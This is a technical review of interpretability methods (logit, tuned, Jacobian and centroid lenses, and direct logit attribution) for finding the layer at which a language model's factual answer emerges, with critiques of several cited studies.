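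This part of the result conflicts less with the original paper than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-word predictions worst of the three, and they regard this as a strength because they did not design it to anticipate the output. It is harder to explain why, in the second part of the GPT-2 test, the logit lens was also better at predicting words up to five places further on. The Jacobian lens should capture these words because its average includes effects on later positions. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and both models are small, so the Jacobian lens's failure may not extend to larger ones. Still, an analyst working on GPT-2 has no good reason to prefer the Jacobian lens.

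Including later positions is a drawback for the Eiffel Tower prompt, because a high score for "France" at the final "of" could mean that the model is likely to write "France" a few words later. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a variant that counts only effects on the same position, which better suits a question about the next word.

Averaging over texts also has a drawback. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked a country's name first or second at its own position from layer 1, but ranked words from their antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more meanings ranked even lower. They attribute this to the averaging, which keeps only a word's consistent effects. The model's state still contained the information, since copying the whole state from a prompt with a different word changed the answer in 80–88% of cases.

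### Comparing a state with other states

All three lenses end with U, so they can only express a state as scores for words. Another approach compares a state with other states from the same model. The analyst collects many prompts that the model answers with "France", saves the state at the last position after layer l, and averages these states into a vector f(l). Prompts answered with "Italy" give a second average, i(l). The analyst then classifies a new state x(l) as "France" if it is closer to f(l) than to i(l).

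The difference between the two squared distances is

‖x − i‖² − ‖x − f‖² = 2 (f − i) · (x − ½(f + i))

with every vector taken at layer l. Like D, this is a dot product with a single direction. The direction now comes from the states at that layer, so it is already in that layer's format. If the model stores "France" one way at layer 3 and another way at layer 6, the averages change with it, and a mere change of format does not appear as a jump. Rana's centroids, mentioned earlier, are averages of this kind.

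The scale of the states also changes with depth, so it is safer to compare layers by how often the nearer average is the right one, or to divide distances by the typical spread of states at each layer.

Gurnee and colleagues built a large version, which they call the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that led up to the word without using it, and averaged the states at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the mean for the other words and corrected for dimensions that vary a lot in every passage. The method can handle words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "blackmail", for which the Jacobian lens gave only "black". Like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer in early layers where an intermediate word should have appeared. Even at the last layer, the model's actual next word was among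 the lens's top ten in only 67% of cases.

An analyst can reduce the risk of early answers by choosing the prompts carefully. If every "France" prompt is about a building in Paris, f(l) will partly represent Paris, and the Eiffel Tower state will be close to f(l) as soon as that state contains any information about Paris. The averages should therefore come from prompts about other subjects, and preferably another relation, such as the country where a person was born. They must not include the test prompt.

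A trained classifier, or probe, can also test whether the information is present. Barez and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may itself compute the answer from other information in the state. They recommend simple probes and a control in which the same probe learns random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the information is present.

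### When two methods agree, and when they differ

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they could fail for different reasons. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model had settled on its answer at successive points in its written reasoning. The logit lens and the tuned lens agreed at least 99.2% of the time. Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words, agreed with the logit lens only about 75% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens did not. The logit lens is therefore best paired with the averages of states, which do not use U.

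A jump is most reliable when it appears in both the logit lens and the averages, within a layer or two of each other, and "France" stays ahead on both afterwards. In that case, the last position had little usable information separating "France" from "Italy" before the jump, and had that information in readable form after it. A jump that appears only in the first third of the network is not very reliable with any lens, because readings there are mostly noise.

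If the averages separate "France" from "Italy" at layer 3 and the logit lens jumps at layer 6, the analyst should report both layers. By layer 3, the state held the answer or something closely tied to it, such as the identity of the tower. Layer 6 made it readable through the logit lens, so it would be wrong to say that the model chose "France" there. To test whether layer 3 held the answer or only the tower's identity, the analyst can rebuild the averages from unrelated subjects and check whether they still separate the two countries at that layer.

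If the tuned lens shows the preference earlier than the logit lens, but the averages change together with the logit lens, the tuned lens is probably predicting what later layers will compute, and the later jump is the better estimate. If the logit lens jumps and the averages do not change, the analyst should first check the divisor and the bias towards particular words. If these checks do not resolve the difference, the analyst should report a range of layers rather than average the two readings.

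## How sudden the change is

Researchers have applied these methods to thousands of questions at a time, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, the answer became identifiable within a single layer, roughly halfway to two-thirds of the way through the network. In another, it appeared abruptly, but only at the very end. In others, early guesses improved over many layers. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different criteria for when an answer had appeared.

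### A one-layer jump

Rana compared each state with averages of other states. The 2,256 questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. One example was which country Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of. Questions of different types shared answers, since "Argentina" can be the country of a person, a town or a film. All four models were versions trained to follow instructions.

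For every answer a and every layer, Rana computed an average state, called the answer's centroid:

c(a) = (1/n) · Σ h(q)

The sum runs over the n training questions that the model answered with a, and h(q) is the state at the last position for question q. Wrong answers count too, so a question about Ponce that the model answered with "Chile" would contribute to the centroid for Chile. The centroids were computed from questions about half of the subjects, and the test questions were about the other half.

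The main measure, readability, is the share of test questions whose state is closer to the centroid of the answer the model gave than to that of any other answer of the same kind. If the states held no information about the answer, readability would be about 4% for countries and 10% for sports. Rana first rescaled the states so that their 128 main directions counted equally, because otherwise a few dimensions with very large values would determine every distance.

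| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Layer of the jump | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Depth of the jump | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the jump | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. That was 39 of the 62 percentage points gained between layer 14 and the later peak, or 63%. In the other three models, the equivalent share was between 61% and 84%. Pooling many questions usually hides jumps, so a jump this large in a pooled figure means that many questions changed at the same layer.

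Two controls show that the states held more than chance or spelling could explain. When Rana paired each state with the answer to a different, randomly chosen fact, readability fell to 6%–8%. A version that used only the question's spelling reached 11%–18%. Before the jump, readability was already between 20% and 55%, above both controls, but it did not grow as the jump approached. This early signal may reflect what the model associates with a name. For example, a Spanish-sounding name makes Argentina more likely than Japan before the model has retrieved anything about the person.

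Two tests also showed that the centroid for an answer such as Argentina is more than a record of the question type or the output direction of the word. Centroids built from one type of question, such as those about people, identified the answers to other types 91% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 94% for ordinary centroids. Removing the output directions of all 62 answer names left readability at 94%. The centroid for Argentina may still represent a plan to say "Argentina" in some other format, which Rana could not rule out.

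The jump was much smaller for sports: 7–19 percentage points, compared with 41–52 for countries, cities and languages. Sports were the only answers that were not proper names, but they all came from a single type of question and there were at most ten of them, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A jump found with countries may not hold for other kinds of answer.

### A second measure that keeps rising

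Readability has a threshold because it depends on which centroid is nearest. Suppose a state is 10.1 units from the "Argentina" centroid and 10.0 from the "Chile" centroid. A tiny shift can reverse the order, and the question then counts as fully readable. If many questions are close to such a boundary, a moderate shift can produce a large jump in the number of readable questions.

The measure of clustering mentioned earlier, which Rana calls tightness, has no threshold:

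T = average squared distance of centroids from their common centre / average squared distance of questions from their own centroid

Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold over the whole network. It rose fastest around the jump and then kept rising for about ten more layers. The two steps at the jump multiplied tightness by less than 3, which accounts for at most 32% of the total rise on a logarithmic scale.

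The two measures are compatible. The answer becomes identifiable for many questions at one layer, and the states for those questions continue to converge long afterwards. The one-layer jump is the relevant result for an analyst who wants to know when the last position first holds usable information about the answer. It does not establish a decisive change as defined earlier, because neither measure is a logit difference or follows a single prompt from start to finish.

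### Moving a state to another answer

A state can hold an answer that the model does not use, so Rana also changed the states. The experiment took between 121 and 233 wrongly answered questions per model, replaced the state h at one layer with

h′ = h + c(right) − c(given)

and let the model continue. If a model had answered "Chile" to the question about Ponce, this would subtract the average "Chile" state and add the average "Argentina" state.

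Before the jump, these moves corrected 0%–1% of the wrong answers. After it, later moves corrected more of them. At 90% of the network's depth, they corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. A move of the same length in a random direction gave the right answer in 2%–4% of cases, although it changed the reply in 14%–34%. Moves towards a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer in 82%–95% of cases, so the effect was not limited to correct answers.

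The early moves might have failed only because they were small. Centroids are close together in early layers, so the moves there covered 3%–5% of the state's length, compared with 42%–49% at 90% depth. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the jump. A full move just before the jump covered 5%–8% of the state's length and corrected 0%–1% of the answers. Half a move at the first tested depth at or after the jump covered 6%–8% and corrected 4%–16%.

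A further test used larger moves at the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. At layer 10, where the jump occurs, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of 224 wrong answers. At layers 3, 6 and 8, a move of that size corrected at most 2%. Increasing it to 44% corrected at most 4%, no more than a random move did.

These matched comparisons are better evidence than the success rates of 83%–97%. A very late move is nearly half as long as the state and has few layers left to pass through, so it could write the answer almost directly into the output. The matched comparisons avoid this problem, but their effects are smaller. Even after the jump, a small move left most wrong answers unchanged.

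Rana suggests that early moves fail because the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, but the study did not test this. In a model that only adds to the residual stream, later layers would have to cancel the inserted vector or add something much larger to overwrite it. The early centroids may instead differ mainly in associations with names, which later layers do not use to choose the answer. In either case, changing the last position's state before the jump is a poor way to change the model's answer.

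### Late answers and missing answers

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) places the change much later in the network, arguing that factual knowledge appears abruptly at the final layers rather than building up gradually. The main evidence comes from testing models without instruction training on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

For each question, Gao used the logit lens to find the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked in the top ten. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 answers, or 85.9%, did not enter the top ten at any intermediate layer. The figure was 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B, 89.8% for Gemma-7B, about 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 27% for Mistral-7B.

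If the correct answer never enters the top ten, the study sets its emergence layer to the last layer, so an answer that never emerges can get the same value as one that emerges late. Suppose that one answer moves from 40th place after layer 27 to first after layer 28, the last layer, while another moves from 4,000th to 3,000th. Both get the value 28, although the second never entered the top ten.

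Using a stricter threshold, Gao counted an answer as present only if it ranked first, and all 817 answers in Qwen2.5-7B then had an emergence layer of 28, the last layer. Yet the same model chose the correct option on only about 22% of the questions when it had to pick between a true answer and false ones. If the correct first token ranked first in the final output equally often, about 180 answers would have emerged at the last layer, and about 640 would never have emerged, even though the label "late" would cover them all. These counts are only an illustration, because the two scores measure different things.

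When Gao loosened the threshold from the top ten words to the top 100, 64.7% of the answers still failed to appear at an intermediate layer. Gao treats this as a sign that the result is robust, but an answer ranked 3,000th falls outside both thresholds, so missing answers would produce the same pattern.

The study's control experiment shows that its measurement can count a missing answer as a late one. Gao repeated the measurement on a task that asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Only 0.5% of answers counted as late in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts. But in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, the figure was 100%. Gao excluded those two models from the comparison because they cannot do the task without examples. The same reasoning would exclude factual questions that a model cannot answer, but the main figures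 include them.

Three other checks do not separate late answers from missing ones:

- **The tuned lens.** It gave almost the same total, 85.7%. But an analyst would expect both lenses to miss an answer that is absent from the final output, since the tuned lens learns to imitate that output. The similar totals also conceal a disagreement. The two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions, so at least 11% of all questions were late under the logit lens and earlier under the tuned lens. For answers that did enter the top ten before the end, the published averages imply a mean entry at about layer 23 with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens.
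- **Removing the final normalisation.** This left the results unchanged. However, normalisation consists largely of dividing the whole state by one number, and that cannot change the order of the logits.
- **Instruction training.** The share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Gao concludes that the training changes where facts emerge. The training may also have made the model more likely to give the expected answer at all, in which case fewer answers would be missing.

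Using only the first token adds another uncertainty, because many reference answers in TruthfulQA are whole sentences, which may start with "The" or "No". Gao found that answers about logical falsehoods emerged at layer 22.1 on average, whereas those about history all had the value 28, and concluded that models compute the first kind earlier than they recall the second. If many of the logic answers begin with "No", another possible explanation is that a common word enters the top ten sooner.

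The same problem affects an experiment on attention heads. For each question, Gao switched off the heads in the recorded emergence layer one at a time and measured how far the correct answer fell in rank. The heads contributed almost equally to the fall. All five models scored below 0.015 on the Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one head accounts for nearly all of the effect. Gao infers that no individual head is responsible for the answer's appearance.

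For most questions in four of the five models, however, the recorded layer was the last one by default. Switching off heads there cannot show which head supplied the answer if the model never came to prefer it, and even if the model did, heads in earlier layers go untested. One would expect an even spread of small changes if the experiment had mostly tested the wrong layer, so the result is weak evidence that recall is spread over many heads.

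An analyst can avoid the problem by recording whether the answer appears at an intermediate layer, only at the last layer, or not at all. Restricting the test to correctly answered questions removes the third possibility. Gupta and colleagues did this with Pythia-6.9B, which Gao also used, and found that single-token answers first ranked top at around layer 15 of 32. They read the layers with the tuned lens, which can show an answer early, so layer 15 may be too low. Still, that result is hard to reconcile with the view that 93.4% of Pythia's factual answers arrive at the last layer.

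Some of Gao's data also fit Rana's result better than the headline figure suggests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 115 answers that entered the top ten before the end did so at about layer 23 on average. Rana found the jump at layer 20 in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The logit lens could easily explain the three-layer gap, because it shows an answer only once the answer is in the output format.

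### Guessing first and refining later

Gupta and colleagues describe the whole process as "guess, then refine". They cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points and used the tuned lens to see which token ranked first after each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, such as "the", compared with about a third in the final output. Roughly 80% of those early top-ranked tokens had been replaced by the end.

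To check whether this pattern came from the lens, the researchers trained another tuned lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on the training. "The" was still the second most common top choice in early layers. The ordinary logit lens instead put mostly rare words at the top, which the researchers attribute to its failure to decode early states.

The lens has to assign probabilities to words whatever the state contains, even after layer 1, where the model itself produces no output. When the state has little information about the next word, a lens trained to match the model's final predictions will do best by favouring frequent words such as "the". Early predictions of these words are therefore good evidence that the information has not yet arrived, but weaker evidence that the model first proposes common words and then rejects them.

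The same account shows that the layer at which a word first reaches the top depends on the type of word. Articles and prepositions got there at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The first token of a long answer needed more layers than the rest. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12. For example, once the model has written "New", it needs fewer layers to predict "York". A jump measured for one token of an answer may therefore not describe the others.

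In these results, the share of early choices that later change falls steadily with depth. But that share is an average over many passages, so it could fall steadily even if individual passages switch suddenly at different layers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "the" could be the top choice through layer 14 and "France" from layer 15. That record would fit both the guess-then-refine account and a sudden change.

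Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied what happens after the top-ranked word stops changing. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. For each of the top five places in the final ranking, they found the layer after which the word in that place stayed the same. The places tended to settle in order, from first to fifth.

Lioubashevski and colleagues argue against gradual refinement, which such findings are sometimes cited to support. They propose that the model works through separate tasks, one for each place, and changes abruptly from one to the next. As evidence, they report that a simple classifier could identify from a state which place the model was working on with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

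The researchers also tested the idea by copying states between positions. In one example, the model predicted "artist" at two positions in the same text, but the prediction settled at layer 25 in the first position and layer 40 in the second. They copied the first position's state from layer 25 into the second position, as the input to layer 26. In pairs like this, the prediction at the second position usually settled immediately. States copied from before the settling layer almost never had this effect.

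This sharp difference could arise without a switch between tasks. The copied state already ranked "artist" first, and "artist" stayed first through every later layer of the original run. It would probably usually stay first after the state was copied to another position in the same text, too.

The settling order may also have a simpler explanation. In a list of 50,000 scores, the gap between first and second place is usually larger than the gap between fourth and fifth. Small additions by later layers are therefore more likely to reorder the lower places. This would also explain why Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order, up to fourth place, in a version of GPT-2 XL with random weights, which has learned no answers.

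The study included a token only if first place in its ranking had settled by 85% of the model's depth, to leave enough layers for the other places to settle. It therefore cannot show how often the leading word changes near the end. The order in which places settle also matters less than it may seem for comparing "France" with "Italy", because "Italy" can move between fifth and eighth place long after "France" has taken a secure lead.

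Even within one model, the gap between the layer where the answer first ranks highest and the layer where it stays there can depend on the prompt. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave GPT-2 questions together with three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. The gap was widest on average when that document was in the middle. This evidence is limited because it comes from a small study of a 12-layer model, with the answers in the prompt.

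Difficulty may have a similar effect. In the family puzzles described earlier, Curth and colleagues found that several of the larger models began to favour the correct relation several layers earlier when the puzzle had fewer steps. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. The preference for the correct answer may therefore jump at a later layer for harder facts than for easy ones.

### The hard decision layer

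The clearest reports of a sudden change come from multiple-choice questions. Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens on four instruction-tuned models, with 100 questions from each of four question sets. At each layer, they ranked the four option letters by their logits. They used the term "hard decision layer" for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improved the most.

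The printed formula for this layer has a sign error. It selects the layer with the largest value of

average rank at layer l − average rank at layer l−1

but a better rank is a lower number. If the average rank improves from 2.42 to 1.01, the expression equals −1.41, and any layer at which the rank got slightly worse would beat it. The terms should be the other way round. The accompanying text describes the largest decrease in rank, and the reported layers fit that description, so the mistake appears to be confined to the formula.

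The chosen layers lay between 56% and 80% of the way through the networks. The largest effect was in Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Guessing would get one in four right. One caption in the paper describes the accuracy figures as averages over all the layers before the chosen layer and over all the layers from it onwards, but another describes them as readings from the layer just before and from the chosen layer itself. If they are averages, the rise from 0.26 to 0.87 does not measure the change from one layer to the next.

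The average ranks are less ambiguous because they come from the two neighbouring layers. They also allow a version of the share-of-rise test. The chosen letter must end at rank 1, so the improvement at one layer can be divided by the total improvement from the layer before it to the end:

| Model | Chosen layer on most sets | Depth | That layer's share of the improvement, across the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
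| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 44%–69% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 54%–68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 94%–99% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 34%–60% |

In Qwen3-4B, almost all of the improvement in the answer's rank came at one layer. In the other three models, one layer also contributed a lot, but about a third to two-thirds of the improvement came at later layers. Calling the change a "hard" decision therefore fits Qwen much better than Granite. These shares might be different if measured by logit difference instead of rank.

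Aravindan and Kejriwal state that each model's layer is the same for every set of questions, but their results include two exceptions, both on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The layer moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32 by the final layer, so some later changes made the answers worse. After further training on questions from the same set, Llama's layer was 18 again. The models did poorly on SuperGPQA, and a rule that always picks the largest step is less reliable when the steps are small and there are only 100 questions.

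The layer stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of options or replaced the letters with numerals. It was also largely the same across the four sets of questions. Questions on different subjects would probably draw on different layers, so the researchers doubt that the model stores the relevant knowledge there. They suggest that the layer has a role specific to multiple choice. The pattern was much weaker on mathematical word problems where the model wrote out its solution.

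### Choosing a letter is a different event

The next word after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" is the answer, "France". If the question is multiple-choice and "France" is option B, the model has to identify France as the right country and then find its letter, which only the prompt links to France. Moving "France" to option D changes only the second step.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* separated the two steps by stating the fact in the prompt, so the model did not need to recall it. Its experiments included questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. The model's main task is to produce the letter for "yellow". The researchers then ran the prompt again with the correct colour under a different letter, and copied the state at the last position from one run to the other.

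In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, the copied state determined the letter from layer 24 onwards. The researchers traced the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head. The logit lens showed the largest increases later, at layers 26 and 29, so the state contained the choice before the lens showed it clearly. Attention layers produced the growing difference between the correct letter and the others, while the MLP layers raised the logits of all four letters about equally.

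The same layer was decisive for a harder set of questions, in which the model had to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. One would expect this if layer 24 handles letters and not the knowledge needed for a particular question.

The timing changed when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. Olmo at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right set of letters at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same at layer 23. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* suggests that Olmo may work out the position of the correct option at layer 24 and the symbol at that position at layer 29. If so, an analyst who saw only the jump at layer 29 might wrongly conclude that the model had just found the answer.

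In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested this division with two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers to identify the correct option from the model's states at two places in the prompt: the line break after the last option, and the words "Answer: (" just before the reply. The questions came from a set of 2,365 on school science. At the line break, the classifiers could identify the correct option in the middle layers. Near the reply, they had difficulty identifying it until the later layers, where their accuracy rose sharply.

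The researchers then shuffled the letters, kept the option texts in their original order, and tested the same classifiers without retraining them. A classifier that had learned to read the letter should now find the new letter, while one that had learned to read the position of the correct text should still find that position. At the line break, the classifiers found the position in the middle layers and failed to find the letter at any layer. Near the reply, they found the letter but not the position in late layers.

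Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option by its content and later convert that choice into a letter. The researchers report that experiments editing the states along the classifiers' directions also support these two steps, which the classifiers alone would not establish.

Gupta and colleagues add evidence that the state at the last position changes partway through the layers, coming to determine which type of answer the model gives. They took this state from a question about the sentiment of a text, whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it while the model was answering a question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still replied with one of the letters. When they did it in later layers, the model replied with "positive" or "negative".

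For a multiple-choice question, a jump at the last position may show only when the letter of the chosen option reaches that position. The model may have selected the option in an earlier layer and at another position, and a logit lens applied only to the last position would miss that selection. The hard decision layer probably marks a jump of this kind, although Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test for this.

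Rana and the multiple-choice study both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which allows a rough comparison. The answers to Rana's open questions became readable at layer 15, while the letters in most of the multiple-choice sets jumped at layer 18. This order is consistent with letters needing an extra step, but doesn't prove that they do, because the two studies used different questions and the logit lens tends to show answers later than centroids do.

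Rana gave the models multiple-choice versions of questions that they had answered wrongly in their own words. The three larger models chose the correct answer for 52% to 60% of these questions, even when the order of the options changed. The correct answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer of the jump for the questions they now got right, while its median rank was between 4 and 8 for those they got wrong again.

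A model may complete the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Italy", with "France" a close second, and still choose France from a list. A multiple-choice curve would show a success at the layer where the letter for France appeared. Finding the layer where the model comes to prefer "France" as the next word requires a prompt that it can complete with that word.

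## Dividing a jump among heads and MLP layers

A jump in the curve shows the layer at which "France" becomes preferred over "Italy", but that layer contains many attention heads and an MLP layer. Direct logit attribution divides the final logit difference among these parts. The final state at the last position is a sum, so an analyst can score each term separately.

### From one sum to a score for each part

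Let u(France) and u(Italy) be the two words' vectors in the unembedding matrix U, and let σ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the state. The analyst can build normalisation's subtraction of the average and its learned scale into the word vectors beforehand. If d is the resulting version of u(France) − u(Italy), then

D(L) = x(L) · d / σ + k

where k comes from the learned shift and is the same for every prompt. Writing x(L) as a sum gives

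D(L) = [x(0) · d + a(1) · d + m(1) · d + … + a(L) · d + m(L) · d] / σ + k

A part that adds the vector c at the last position therefore contributes

c · d / σ

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the same formula scores each head. Ferrando and colleagues show in their primer that it also works for a single MLP neuron, which adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation.

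The constant k does not come from any head or MLP layer, but it can be large. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for the TransformerLens software library reports that in GPT-2 small, the learned shift favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit, whatever the prompt.

In the invented step curve, "France" gained 4.0 of its final lead of 5.0 at layer 6. With k set to 0, the attribution might look like this:

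| Part of the invented model | Contribution to the final lead |
|---|---|
| Embedding and layers 1–5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 6, head A | 1.6 |
| Layer 6, head B | 1.1 |
| Layer 6, head C | 0.5 |
| Layer 6, all other heads | 0.2 |
| Layer 6, MLP layer | 0.6 |
| Layers 7 and 8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Attention contributes 3.4 of the 4.0 jump, or 85%, and head A alone contributes 40%. The 0.2 from the other heads might be the sum of several small contributions, or of one head at +0.9 and another at −0.7. It is safer to list each head's signed contribution before grouping any heads.

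### Which words a head reads

A head's output is itself a sum, with one term for each position the head reads. If w(j) is the attention weight on position j, and v(j) is the vector that the value and output matrices produce from the state there, then position j contributes

w(j) · [v(j) · d] / σ

Chughtai and colleagues used this to separate heads that read the subject from heads that read the relation. For each head, they separately summed the contributions from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, then averaged each sum over prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if its subject average was more than ten times its relation average, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They describe these boundaries as somewhat arbitrary.

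Attention weights alone would be a less reliable guide because they do not show what a head copies. However, Chughtai and colleagues found that the weights agreed well with their classification.

The result also depends on the comparison word. The table below gives contributions to "France" minus "Italy" and to "France" minus the average word, the comparison Chughtai and colleagues used. It adds head D, one of the "other heads" in layer 6, which raises every country's logit about equally.

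| Invented head | "France" minus "Italy": from subject | From relation | "France" minus average word: from subject | From relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Under the ten-to-one rule for the right-hand columns, A is a subject head, B is mixed and D is a relation head. An analyst who used only "Italy" as a foil would miss D, although it may be one of the main reasons the model names a country at all. Using the raw logit of "France" would be worse than either comparison, because a part that adds 3 to every logit would score 3 without changing any probability.

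Head B gets 0.5 of its contribution to "France" minus "Italy" from the relation's tokens. The words "is in the country of" are the same in a prompt about the Colosseum, so apart from a general bias towards "France", they cannot favour one country over the other. Earlier layers must have copied information about the tower to those positions. The split therefore shows which positions a head read from, though the information may have originated at other positions.

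In their earlier study of how models use context, Ferrando and colleagues tried to trace contributions back to the input tokens. They estimated how much of each intermediate state came from each token, then divided that state's contribution among the tokens in the same proportions. In their worked example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" accounts for half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. This method identified the grammatically relevant word more often than the simpler split when that word was far from the prediction. On other tasks, the two did about equally well. The method assumes that each state is a weighted average of the states in the layer below, which is only roughly true.

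### Fixed or recomputed normalisation

The formula treats σ as a constant, fixed at its value in the actual run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this does not change the model's computed output, so the contributions add up exactly to the real logit difference.

They need not match the steps in the logit-lens curve, because the lens divides each intermediate state by that state's own divisor. Write σ(l) for the divisor after layer l. The rise at layer l is then

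D(l) − D(l−1) = [a(l) + m(l)] · d / σ(l) + x(l−1) · d × [1/σ(l) − 1/σ(l−1)]

The first term is what the layer wrote. The second is the change in the existing lead caused by rescaling alone. If layer 7 wrote nothing that distinguished "France" from "Italy" but made the divisor 25% larger, the lead measured by the lens would fall from 4.5 to 3.6, while layer 7's attribution score would be zero.

A smaller effect of this kind explains why the earlier readings of layer 6 were 3.2 for attention and 0.8 for the MLP layer, not 3.4 and 0.6. Before the layer, the lead was 0.5. The attention layer added 3.4, which would make 3.9, but the lens showed 3.7 because the divisor was about 5% larger at that point. The MLP layer then added 0.6 and brought the divisor back down, which raised the lead by another 0.2. If the analyst uses the last layer's divisor throughout, the second term disappears and the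 curve's steps equal the attributions.

An alternative is to subtract a part's output from the final state, normalise again, and see how much the logit difference changes. Removing head A would take away 1.6, leaving 3.4. If its removal also made the divisor 5% smaller, the remaining lead would grow to about 3.6, so the measured effect of head A would be 1.4. This method measures something slightly different, which is how the output would change if head A's direct contribution were missing. Effects measured this way generally do not add up to the total.

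In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the fixed-divisor score with the recomputed effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 passages of text. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect. After they replaced each divisor with a constant and briefly retrained the model, the difference was exactly zero. The retrained versions of GPT-2 predict text almost as well as the originals, but they are noticeably overconfident, and their internal workings are similar but not identical to those of the originals.

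The 49% error is an average over all heads on ordinary text, so it is little evidence of whether the largest heads keep their order. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made the same kind of comparison on a task about numbers and found that the two measures differed only in magnitude. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the fixed divisor is a reasonable default. However, head C at 0.5 and the MLP layer at 0.6 are close enough that their order could easily reverse under the other measure, so it is worth computing both measures for the heads and layers that matter most.

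### One prompt or many

A score from one prompt describes only that prompt. TransformerLens runs eight sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" through GPT-2 small. The correct name's logit is higher than the other name's by 3.6 on average, but the difference ranges from 1.7 to 5.8. A head's score may vary partly because the divisor also differs between prompts.

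The eight sentences form four pairs, each with the correct and incorrect names swapped, which removes the bias towards "John". The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts can remove a similar bias from the score of a single head or MLP layer. Taking half the difference between a head's contributions on the two prompts leaves only what depends on the landmark, so a head that favours "France" by the same amount on both prompts scores zero.

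Averaging can also hide heads that matter for only some answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer open model, completes prompts about which sport an athlete plays. One head was consistently important only for baseball players. An average over all the sports would make such a head look moderately useful for every sport. Head scores may also vary from country to country, so the analyst should report them for each answer as well as overall.

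### Direct and indirect effects

Attribution counts only what a part writes directly to the output. If an MLP layer at "Tower" retrieves "France" and a head then copies it to the final "of", the head receives the whole score and the MLP layer receives none, because the MLP layer's output is not a term in the last position's sum. Even at the last position, a head in layer 4 might write the tower's identity in a direction perpendicular to d. If the MLP layer in layer 6 turned this into "France", attribution would credit the MLP layer and give the head zero, although the answer depended on both.

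The effect that a part has through later parts is its indirect effect. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a one-layer model, whose output is

attention · U + MLP(attention + x) · U + x · U

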